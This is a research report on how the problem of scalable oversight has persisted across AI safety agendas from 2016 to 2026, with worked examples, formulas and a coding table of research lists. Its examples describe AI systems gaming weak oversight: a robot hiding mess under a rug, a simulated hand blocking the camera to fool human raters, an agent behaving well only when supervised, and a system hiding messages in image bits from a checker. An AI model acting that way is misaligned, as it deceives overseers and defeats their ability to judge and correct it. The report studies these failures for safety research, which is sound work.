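# The persistence of scalable oversight across AI safety research agendas

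## What is scalable oversight, and when does a research problem count as stable?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system well when reliable judgements of its work are scarce, or when the work is beyond the supervisor's ability to judge. It is a problem in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five problems they thought researchers could start experimenting on immediately. The term is still in use ten years later, though the systems that people now have to supervise are very different from the ones Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

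"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot's owner could judge its work well by inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. But a robot that learns by trial and error needs a great many attempts, and nobody has time to inspect each one that closely. So the owner relies on quicker signs, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that learns from those signs alone may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. In a smaller example from the same paper, the robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The way to check that it can tell them apart is to ask people whether they have lost anything, which they will put up with only occasionally. In both examples, people can judge the work but don't have time to check every attempt.

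*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, bundles of code changes that a colleague reads and approves before they join the main program. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, as automated reviewers took on more of the work.

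The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but He and colleagues call this a coarse measure that misses many defects. The record of an approval also doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

That is only one company, and an unusually keen one. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who answered the question, 47% said changes were too large to review comfortably at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. One interviewee said "lots of people just rubber stamp" these changes. Most respondents already used AI to help them review, but they found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. *These Aren't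 the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports a milder problem in a large collection of pull requests. Many AI-generated ones get no review at all, but within a given project, people take part in reviewing them about as often as they do for human-written code.

The parallel with the robot is loose in one respect, since the robot's owner gives a verdict to train the robot, while the code reviewer gives one to accept or refuse a piece of work. Both face the same shortage, however. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

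### The machine-learning terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It earns one point only when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many rounds it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold. The reward for taking action a in situation s is usually written r(s, a), and the system looks for the rule of behaviour that makes the expected total of r as large as possible. Measuring r takes one glance at a thermometer in this example, but it takes hours for the cleaning robot if r is to be the reward the owner really cares about.

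The true objective is what the designers want, as a full and competent evaluation would score it. A proxy is a signal that is easier to measure, which they use instead even though it tracks the true objective imperfectly. For example, the amount of visible dirt is a proxy for how clean a room is.

A language model is a system that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building one, when developers train it to make these predictions on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes the result as a foundation for later training, but it is a rough one. Lambert gives a large pretrained model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida,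 internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. A model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Much of that further training relies on a reward model, which predicts how an overseer would score an output. The overseer is whoever judges the work, a person or sometimes a weaker model. Developers typically show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and fit the reward model to thousands of these choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model, using the reward model's scores as the reward r. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

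RLHF extends human judgement by using a reward model that can score any number of answers. The reward model is only a proxy for that judgement, and a language model trained too hard against it learns to produce answers that score well but are not good. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace the usefulness of RLHF to the fact that, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. They argue that if models keep improving, direct human supervision will become impractical, and for some tasks impossible.

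### Ten years of changing systems

In 2016 the field's most prominent systems were game-playing agents, which, according to Burden, had reached human level on most Atari games and beaten a world champion at Go. Pretrained language models became central around 2019 and 2020, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Chat models trained on human feedback followed in 2022. *Made in Hungary* (2026), which includes a short history of language models, dates InstructGPT to early that year and ChatGPT to November. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Agents, which use tools and act over many steps to complete a task, began to dominate in 2024 and 2025, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats 2025 to the present as their era.

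Each of these is a paradigm shift in the loose sense of a change in the dominant way of building AI. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the phrase famous, meant something stricter by it. The shifts differ in size, and the later systems build on the earlier ones. DeepSeek made R1 by further training a language model it had already pretrained, and by Lambert's figures the extra reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the compute. The step from game players to language models was a much larger change. A game player started from nothing and had a score to maximize, whereas a language model starts from a vast stock of human writing, and most of what people want from it has no built-in score. So a problem that was listed in 2016 and is still listed today has lasted through more change than one that first appeared in 2022.

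### What a list of problems is evidence of

An agenda document is a paper, report or survey that lists the problems its authors think AI safety researchers should work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, lists scalable oversight, avoiding negative side effects (a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker), avoiding reward hacking (it switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess), safe exploration (it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet) and robustness to distributional shift (it uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous).

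Research agendas are useful because researchers mostly publish what they have done, and an agenda is one of the few places where they write down what they think nobody has done yet. Because agendas are dated, reading them in order gives a rough record of what a field believed it still had to solve.

However, the entries in that record are not independent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda, and they note that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom outsiders treat as an expert. People writing a list in 2025 learned the field partly from earlier lists. Ten lists could therefore name the same problem because each writer chose it independently, or because later writers copied the first.

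A problem's place on a research agenda shows that it is getting attention. It is poor evidence of difficulty or progress, since a problem can stay on the lists simply because few people have tried it, or after it has been half solved. Conservation scientists have faced the same issue. In 2008 a group of them drew up 100 priority questions about protecting the world's biodiversity. About a decade later, in *Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues rated each question separately on its relevance and on the effort that had gone into it. A question could rate highly on both and still have no answer.

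Attention to a research problem can also change for reasons other than progress on it. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, review work that treats the choice of topic as part of how scientists compete with one another. In AI safety, the arrival of a new kind of system seems to have a large effect on which topics get attention. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts safety papers by topic and finds that agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% of papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links the change to the field's move towards large language models. Some of the yearly samples are small, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to noise. It doesn't show that the questions were answered, or even that fewer papers were written about them, since a topic's share can shrink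 while its number of papers holds steady if the field is growing fast.

### Name, question and rank

A research problem is stable if agenda documents keep listing it after the dominant kind of system has changed. "Keep listing" is ambiguous, because a later document can drop a problem's name, its question or its rank while keeping the other two.

A constant name is the easiest sign of stability to check, and probably the weakest. The name was not quite settled even at the start, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in its body.

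A research problem's question is what researchers are trying to find out. Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions of the problem. In 2016 it was how to make effective use of limited human oversight. By 2022, in a paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, it was how to supervise systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. With unlimited time, the robot's owner could solve the first problem by inspecting every cleaned office, but the extra time might not help a supervisor who cannot follow the work at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the 2016 paper for a question about systems whose capabilities may exceed those of their evaluator, so the old name and citation can appear with the newer wording. It is not yet settled whether the newer question replaced the old one or grew out of it.

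Researchers can also study the same question without using its name. Newman and colleagues use the vocabulary of code review to describe people who have more machine output than they have time to judge. Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output, which is surprising because the problem sounds close to what the cleaning robot's owner needed to solve.

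Rank, a problem's standing among the others, is the hardest to judge from a document. Amodei and colleagues grouped their five problems by what had gone wrong (a bad objective, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, or bad behaviour during learning) and did not order them by importance. Later lists may be much longer, and inclusion on a list of fifty does not indicate the same standing as inclusion on a list of five. When a document gives no ranking, indirect clues include the space, number of papers and funding a problem gets.

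This report tests the claim that scalable oversight is the most stable problem in AI safety, meaning that the field has held on to it more firmly than to any other, from the game-playing systems of 2016 to the agents of 2026. Showing that scalable oversight lasted is not enough, because reward hacking may have lasted just as well. The answer could also differ for a problem's name, its question and its rank, so scalable oversight has to be more stable than other problems on each one.

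## What did the 2016 agenda ask for, and what came of it?

In section 5 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues treat the office owner's careful inspections as a limited resource and ask how best to use them. They suggest combining a few checks against the true objective with frequent checks against a proxy, which the designers might supply or the system might learn. The abstract's name for the problem, "scalable supervision", suits this version well, since "supervision" in machine learning ordinarily means the labels and rewards a learner receives.

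Using limited oversight better would also help with other problems on the list. A glance at the floor won't reveal a broken vase in the next room or a mess under the rug, so training on such quick checks makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues turn this into a learning problem that they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one cleaning of the office. Suppose there are N episodes, and write R_i for the true reward of episode i. Let m_i be 1 if the agent gets to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

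- the agent sees R_i only where m_i = 1, which happens on a small share p of the episodes
- the agent's score is R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N, over all the episodes

In ordinary reinforcement learning every m_i is 1. Here most are 0, but the hidden rewards still count toward the score, so a robot that cleaned well only when the owner was inspecting would do badly. The same definition works for individual steps within an episode.

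In the random version, the agent sees randomly chosen rewards, while in the active version it asks to see the rewards it expects to learn most from. The active agent must keep both its requests and its total training time low. Amodei and colleagues found the active version more interesting.

The baseline is to throw away the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. If p is 10%, the agent then needs ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of rewards. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible. In the random version, any gain over the baseline has to come from the unlabelled episodes.

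A made-up example shows how that could work. A robot cleans an office 1,000 times, and the owner inspects 100 of those attempts at random. The true reward is 1 if the office is really clean and 0 if it isn't. The robot's camera checks for visible dirt after every attempt, whether or not the owner inspects. In 900 attempts the robot vacuums, and in the other 100 it sweeps the mess under the rug. Say the inspections come out like this:

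| What the robot did | Attempts inspected | No visible dirt | Really clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuumed | 90 | 60 | 57 |
| Swept under the rug | 10 | 10 | 1 |

"No visible dirt" looks like a good proxy overall. Of the 70 offices that looked clean, 58 (83%) were clean, and none of the 30 with visible dirt were. But a robot that relied on the proxy alone would hide dirt with the rug instead of vacuuming, because the rug leaves no visible dirt every time and vacuuming does so only 67% of the time. In the inspections, 95% of the offices that looked clean after vacuuming were clean, compared with 10% of those that looked clean after the rug was used. The average true reward is therefore about 0.63 for vacuuming and 0.10 for the rug.

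The uninspected attempts help the robot make finer choices, such as which route to take. Suppose it split its 900 vacuuming attempts evenly among 30 routes around the office. The owner inspected only about three attempts on each route, too few to tell a good route from a mediocre one, but the camera checked all 30 attempts on each. If one route left no visible dirt 27 times out of 30 and another did so 15 times, the robot can estimate their true rewards as 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 and 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.48. This assumes that the 95% holds on every route.

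Rare tricks are harder to catch. If the robot tried the rug only five times in the 1,000 attempts, there would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that random inspections missed all five. The robot would then conclude that the rug always worked and start using it constantly. If the owner kept inspecting 10% of attempts, this wouldn't last long, since the chance of missing the next twenty in a row is about 12%. But an owner who stopped inspecting after the first thousand would never find out. In the active version, the robot could ask for an inspection as soon as it tried something as unusual as lifting the rug.

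Amodei and colleagues hoped that this kind of training would also reward openness. Hiding a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, and the agent needs that link to learn from the user's reactions. The incentive to be open depends on the inspections being accurate when they happen. If the owner never looked under the rug during inspections, the last row of the table would read 10, 10 and 10.

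### The methods they proposed

Amodei and colleagues list four ways to use the unlabelled episodes. One, supervised reward learning, trains a model to predict the reward from what happened in an episode, then fills in the missing rewards with its predictions and gives these less weight than real ones. The office example does this by counting. Another, semi-supervised or active reward learning, aims to train a good predictor with fewer labels. In a game like Space Invaders, the agent might request the number of points it got when an enemy ship blew up, and skip the uneventful stretches.

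Unsupervised value iteration and unsupervised model learning use unscored episodes without guessing their reward, because every episode shows what tends to follow from each action. A robot can learn from an uninspected attempt that an overfull dustbag spills, and work out later whether that matters. In value iteration, the agent uses these observations to improve its estimate of how much future reward each situation leads to. In model learning, it uses them to build a better predictive model of its surroundings, which it then uses to plan.

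"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests two approaches outside this framework. Distant supervision replaces evaluations of individual decisions with rough rules or facts about the decisions as a whole. For example, a developer might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and hands each one to sub-agents, which may divide it further. The top-level agent learns from the rare true reward, while the sub-agents get frequent artificial rewards for completing their parts.

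According to a footnote, sub-agents in hierarchical reinforcement learning may earn their artificial rewards without serving the top-level agent's goal. The top-level agent would then have the same problem with its sub-agents that the owner has with the robot.

### Christiano's essays and MIRI's "informed oversight"

According to another footnote, the paper's discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors, Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. In his essays from this period, Christiano considers a system that answers questions and learns from the scores people give its answers. Scoring takes more work than writing a set of example answers, which developers can reuse for every new system. Scores apply only to one system's answers, and people have to supply new ones as those answers change.

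Christiano suggested training a second model to predict the scores while the first was still learning, and spending people's time on the most informative cases. He also thought comparisons might work better than absolute scores. A scoring scale has to become stricter as the system improves, but people can keep judging which of two answers is better.

The essays had a more ambitious purpose than saving labour. Christiano was working on "counterfactual oversight", in which a system does what its operator would approve of if they checked, even though they check only a few decisions. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from advanced technology. According to the project summary, the motive was that human control becomes more limiting and more expensive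 as AI becomes more capable. So even in 2016, the interest in feedback that takes little human effort came partly from a concern about systems much stronger than cleaning robots.

In July 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had until then worked mostly on mathematical theory, announced a machine-learning agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) defines one of the agenda's eight problems, "informed oversight", as the problem of how to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer judge its performance accurately.

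Taylor and colleagues' main example is a system that writes novels. An overseer much cleverer than the system may still fail to notice that it has copied an existing book and reworded it. Anyone comparing the two books would see the copying, but the overseer first has to find the right book. Following Christiano, they argue that being cleverer than the system isn't enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

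In a second example, one system draws pictures of cats, and another has to check that the first isn't hiding messages to a third party in the least significant bits of the image. Those bits look random whether or not they contain an encrypted message. Without the third party's private key, the checker has no effective way to detect a message, however intelligent it is.

One remedy Taylor and colleagues discuss, again from Christiano, is to have the system produce a report along with each action. For a novel, this could be a list of the works it borrows from. Training would have to reward an informative report even when the information lowers the action's score. They admit they don't know what form a report would need to take to expose offences that nobody has thought of.

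The 2016 agenda describes informed oversight as related to scalable oversight but "slightly different". Scalable oversight is for cases where human feedback is expensive, while informed oversight is for complex systems that might deceive, even if feedback is cheap. A chart in *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the agenda, links the two with a tilde, which marks similarities that are sometimes very rough.

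The examples suggest that the distinction between them isn't sharp. More inspection time wouldn't help the system checking the cat pictures, but enough time in a library would probably reveal that the novel was copied.

### The human-preferences experiment

The best-known follow-up was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on it, had also co-written the 2016 agenda. The team wanted to train agents on human judgement alone, with no built-in reward, but the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score directly. So the team trained a reward model to do the scoring, which makes this a case of supervised reward learning from the 2016 list.

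Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the reward model's predictions. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. Training updated the reward model to fit the person's choices so far.

The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each moment. Write S(A) for the sum of these over clip A, and S(B) for the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

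P(A preferred) = exp(S(A)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))]

This works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training then minimizes the following loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −[μ(A) · log P(A preferred) + μ(B) · log P(B preferred)]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and both μ(A) and μ(B) are one half for a tie. If S(A) is 2 and S(B) is 1, the model gives A a 73% chance. The loss is about 0.31 if the person chooses A and about 1.31 if they choose B, and training adjusts the model's predictions to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice wouldn't distort the model too much.

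They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in every task. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the Atari agents often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, though they learned a good deal in most games. In Qbert, an agent trained on human feedback couldn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on human feedback beat an ordinary algorithm trained on the game's own reward, because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking other cars and the game did not. Each result for human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

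The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The robot gained about 70 hours of experience in that time, according to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the same work. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

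People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings in human time would soon have diminishing returns. That seems right for tasks like these, where a person can judge a clip in a few seconds.

The 2017 experiment is a weaker answer to the question about the office, however. There, careful inspections lasting hours were scarce, and the problem was how to combine them with signals that were easier to get. People in the experiment typically took three to five seconds over a comparison, which is closer to the owner's glance at the floor. The reward model greatly reduced the number of these quick judgements needed, but there were no slower, better judgements to correct them against.

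A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people rating the clips, and they rewarded it. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have reinforced the trick, since the raters would have kept approving it. The problem looks more like one of informed oversight than a shortage of feedback, although a longer look from a second angle would have shown whether the robot was holding the object.

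The experiment also supports the worry about stopping inspections early. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and that repeated the same sequence in extremely long rallies.

### Which of the proposals did researchers take up?

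Amodei and colleagues had proposed a series of increasingly difficult experiments. Researchers would start with simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, showing the agent the reward on a random 10% of episodes. They would move on to Atari games, and then to tasks such as robot locomotion with a person supplying the reward. The 2017 experiment covered all three kinds of task, at least in simulation, but used comparisons of clips instead of occasional true rewards.

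The closest attempt at the semi-supervised set-up came in December 2016. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) cite both Christiano's essay and the agenda, and describe their algorithm as the first practical one for this problem with large neural networks. They hid the reward in certain settings rather than in certain episodes. For example, a simulated cheetah-like robot could see its reward when jumping a 0.2-metre wall, but not a 0.5-metre one. Their method treats the agent's successful attempts in the rewarded settings as demonstrations, and uses them to infer the reward in the other settings.

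The cheetah cleared the wall in 79% of tests, against 56% for the baseline, which learned only where the reward was visible. On a task that required steering around an obstacle, the figures were 79% and 65%. Fitting a reward predictor to the visible rewards, the most obvious of the 2016 proposals, raised the cheetah's success rate to 73% but cut success on the obstacle task to 29%. A predictor fitted in one setting can be wrong in another, and an agent that relies on it may perform worse than one that learns only where the reward is visible.

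Progress on the active version was slower. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, directly studied how an agent should choose when to look at its reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward minus a fixed penalty for each look.

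In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average payoffs. The best plan is to accept a penalty to observe payoffs for a while and then stop observing for good, because information becomes less useful as the time left to use it shrinks. It is hard to know when to stop. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values each observation separately stops too early, while an exact calculation becomes impractically large.

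When actions also change the agent's situation, the agent can learn how its surroundings work without asking questions, and save its questions for rewards that could affect its choices. It gains nothing by asking about the reward of a situation that it will pass through whatever it does. Krueger and colleagues tested these ideas only on tiny problems, such as a four-by-four grid. Schulze and Evans continued the work in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), also on small problems that a table can describe in full.

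These experiments left out some of the proposals most relevant to safety. Amodei and colleagues had suggested an Atari game in which the agent could alter the score on the screen without altering the real one, to test whether an agent that rarely sees the real score learns to distrust the displayed score. Neither Finn and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues ran that test, or tried distant supervision or a hierarchy of agents.

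A much closer match to the original set-up appeared in language models about nine years later. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek-R1 made prominent, gives a model problems with known answers and rewards it for answering correctly. Someone has to supply those answers. Developers can instead reward a proxy, such as the answer the model gives most often, but the model may then grow more confident in its mistakes until training collapses.

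*TraPO* (2025) uses a small set of problems with known answers to keep the proxy accurate on the rest, and comes close to the performance of full supervision with 10% of the labels. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does slightly better than full supervision with the same share. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes an active version, which chooses which problems people should label.

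These papers cite the cost of labelling as the reason for the work, and Amodei and colleagues had expected semi-supervised reinforcement learning to be useful apart from safety. The tasks also suit the 2016 assumptions unusually well, because known answers are expensive to collect but checking a model's answer against one is easy.

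## Which problems stayed on the field's lists, and which dropped out?

If scalable oversight is the most stable problem in AI safety, the field's other problems must have lasted less well. The table below follows nine problems through eight lists, the first from 2014 and the last from 2026. Five of them are the problems of the 2016 agenda. The other four are:

- corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction and shutdown
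- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model
- deception of people by AI systems
- dangerous-capability evaluation, which means testing whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon

### The lists and the coding rule

Two of the lists are older than the name "scalable oversight". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out an agenda for MIRI that was mostly about the mathematics of ideal reasoning. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covered law and economics as well as computer science. This second list first came out in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

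In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed five problems, and Taylor and colleagues listed eight for MIRI. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into simple computer games in which an agent moves around a grid. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compared earlier agendas and identified the problems that several of them shared. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of tasks.) *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) described 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up the newest list, a set of research priorities, in Singapore in 2026.

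The table uses four codes:

- **Main**: the title of one of the list's main items names the problem.
- **Sub**: the title of a smaller part names it, even if that is only a bold phrase at the start of a paragraph.
- **Other**: the writers discuss the problem under another name or as part of another topic.
- **–**: the problem is absent or gets only a passing mention.

Ordinary synonyms count as a problem's name. "Reward gaming" counts as reward hacking, "low impact" as avoiding side effects, "safe interruptibility" as corrigibility, and "transparency" as interpretability. Critch and Krueger's report runs to more than 100 pages, so its codes are based only on the titles of its 29 directions. The strict count includes Main and Sub, and the loose count also includes Other.

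| List | Side effects | Reward hacking | Scalable oversight | Safe exploration | Robustness | Corrigibility | Interpretability | Deception | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Sub | Other | – | – | Other | Sub | – | Other | – |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Other | Other | – | – | Other | Other | – | – | – |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Main | Other | Other | – | Other | Other | Other | Other | – |
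| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | – | – | – | – |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Main | Main | – | Main | Main | Main | – | Other | – |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | Sub | Sub | Other | Other | Other | Main | Main | – | – |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | – | – | Other | – | – | Main | Main | – | – |
| Singapore list, 2026 | Other | Sub | Sub | – | Sub | Other | Sub | Sub | Sub |
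| **Strict count** | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Loose count** | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Scalable oversight has a heading on only two of the eight lists, and it ranks behind four other problems even on the loose count.

The table favours older problems, since six of the eight lists date from 2018 or earlier. Side effects comes first on the strict count because it was popular in those years, and neither later list has a heading for it. The early lists also aren't independent of one another. MIRI described a fair bit of overlap between its two agendas and the 2016 agenda.

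### Where the early lists put oversight

Some of the codes for scalable oversight were close calls. Russell and colleagues suggest research on "applying human judgment efficiently to the highest-value decisions" in a passage about automated vehicles, where a person and a machine have to hand control back and forth. This is almost exactly what the owner of the cleaning robot needs, but it is half a sentence at the end of a paragraph, so the table lists it as a passing mention.

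Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem called ambiguity identification. A system trained on many scenes of happy people, labelled "good", may conclude that people value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build simple smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices what its training examples leave ambiguous and asks its operators about it.

Taylor and colleagues kept this problem on their list and illustrated it with a well-known story about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, the network did suspiciously well because it had learned to measure brightness. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day, and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day. A better system would detect that it had never been shown a Soviet tank under cloud and ask for guidance.

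Ambiguity identification means recognizing when the training data is insufficient to settle the correct reward. Taylor and colleagues call this "very similar" to robustness to distributional shift, so the table counts it there. But a system that asks people only when its examples don't settle the answer also saves human effort. Taylor and colleagues note that they put part of scalable oversight under ambiguity identification, whereas Amodei and colleagues treat scalable oversight as a separate problem. Informed oversight is another of MIRI's eight headings, so scalable oversight was already spread over two topics on MIRI's 2016 list. Counting ambiguity identification as oversight in 2014 too would raise oversight's loose count from five to six.

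Leike and colleagues listed scalable oversight among the problems they had left out because they found them harder to turn into grid games, not because they thought them unimportant. They don't say why oversight was hard, but one likely reason is that a game's program can easily compute the true objective at every step, so any shortage of good judgements would be artificial. Such a test was still possible to build. They mention that OpenAI's Gym, a collection of practice environments, already had a few safety tasks on interruptibility and scalable oversight, all based on the toy problem of balancing a pole on a cart.

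One of the grid games does involve a supervisor. A short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it if the supervisor is present. The supervisor is there half the time, and the agent can see when. A well-behaved agent should take the long way round every time. Leike and colleagues compare an agent that does so only when supervised to diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests, and suggest random inspections as one remedy. The table lists the game under deception because of this failure. The cleaning robot's owner has a milder version of the problem, since the robot doesn't know in advance which offices the owner will inspect.

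The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues is the strongest evidence against scalable oversight having been a fixture from the start. They looked specifically for problems that recurred across agendas and found seven groups: specifying the right values, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and consequences for society. Scalable oversight isn't among them. They put MIRI's informed oversight under intelligibility, as part of understanding an agent's decisions, and debate, in which two systems point out flaws in each other's suggestions to help a human judge, under value specification. The value specification section also covers a proposal to chain agents together in a hierarchy so that the person at the top can give more accurate approval. Researchers were therefore working on scalable oversight in 2018, but Everitt and colleagues didn't see it as one problem.

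Critch and Krueger have no direction called scalable oversight. The closest title is direction 17, "hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning", which sounds related to the hierarchical methods Amodei and colleagues had suggested. Critch and Krueger use the phrase "side effects" throughout, but they mean the harm a line of research might do to society, so the table doesn't count it.

A problem's absence from one of these lists is often weak evidence about its importance. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that few people were working on, so they left out program verification, which they called "absolutely crucial" but which already had an active research community. Critch and Krueger declined to rank their directions.

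### The lists since 2021

Only two of the lists in the table come from after 2018, when the field changed most. Five more lists help fill this gap, at least for scalable oversight and for robustness, the problem that comes closest to it on later lists.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It had no heading for scalable oversight, although two of its co-authors had also co-written the 2016 agenda. It covered the substance of the problem when discussing systems that learn to game human approval. The table therefore classifies oversight as Other and robustness as Main for this paper.

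The lists from 2023 onwards are very different. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, gives scalable oversight its own section and names robustness as one of the four aims of alignment. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long document by Usman Anwar and colleagues, gives scalable oversight only a low-level subsection (3.3.7), under the flaws in how researchers evaluate language models. That placement is unexpected, because in 2016 scalable oversight was a problem about training a system. Robustness appears on the same list mainly as the problem of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

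Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety refers to scalable oversight as "amplified oversight" and pairs it with "robust training" as ways to build an aligned model. The plan has no heading called "scalable oversight." Anthropic's 2025 recommended research directions have headings for both scalable oversight and adversarial robustness.

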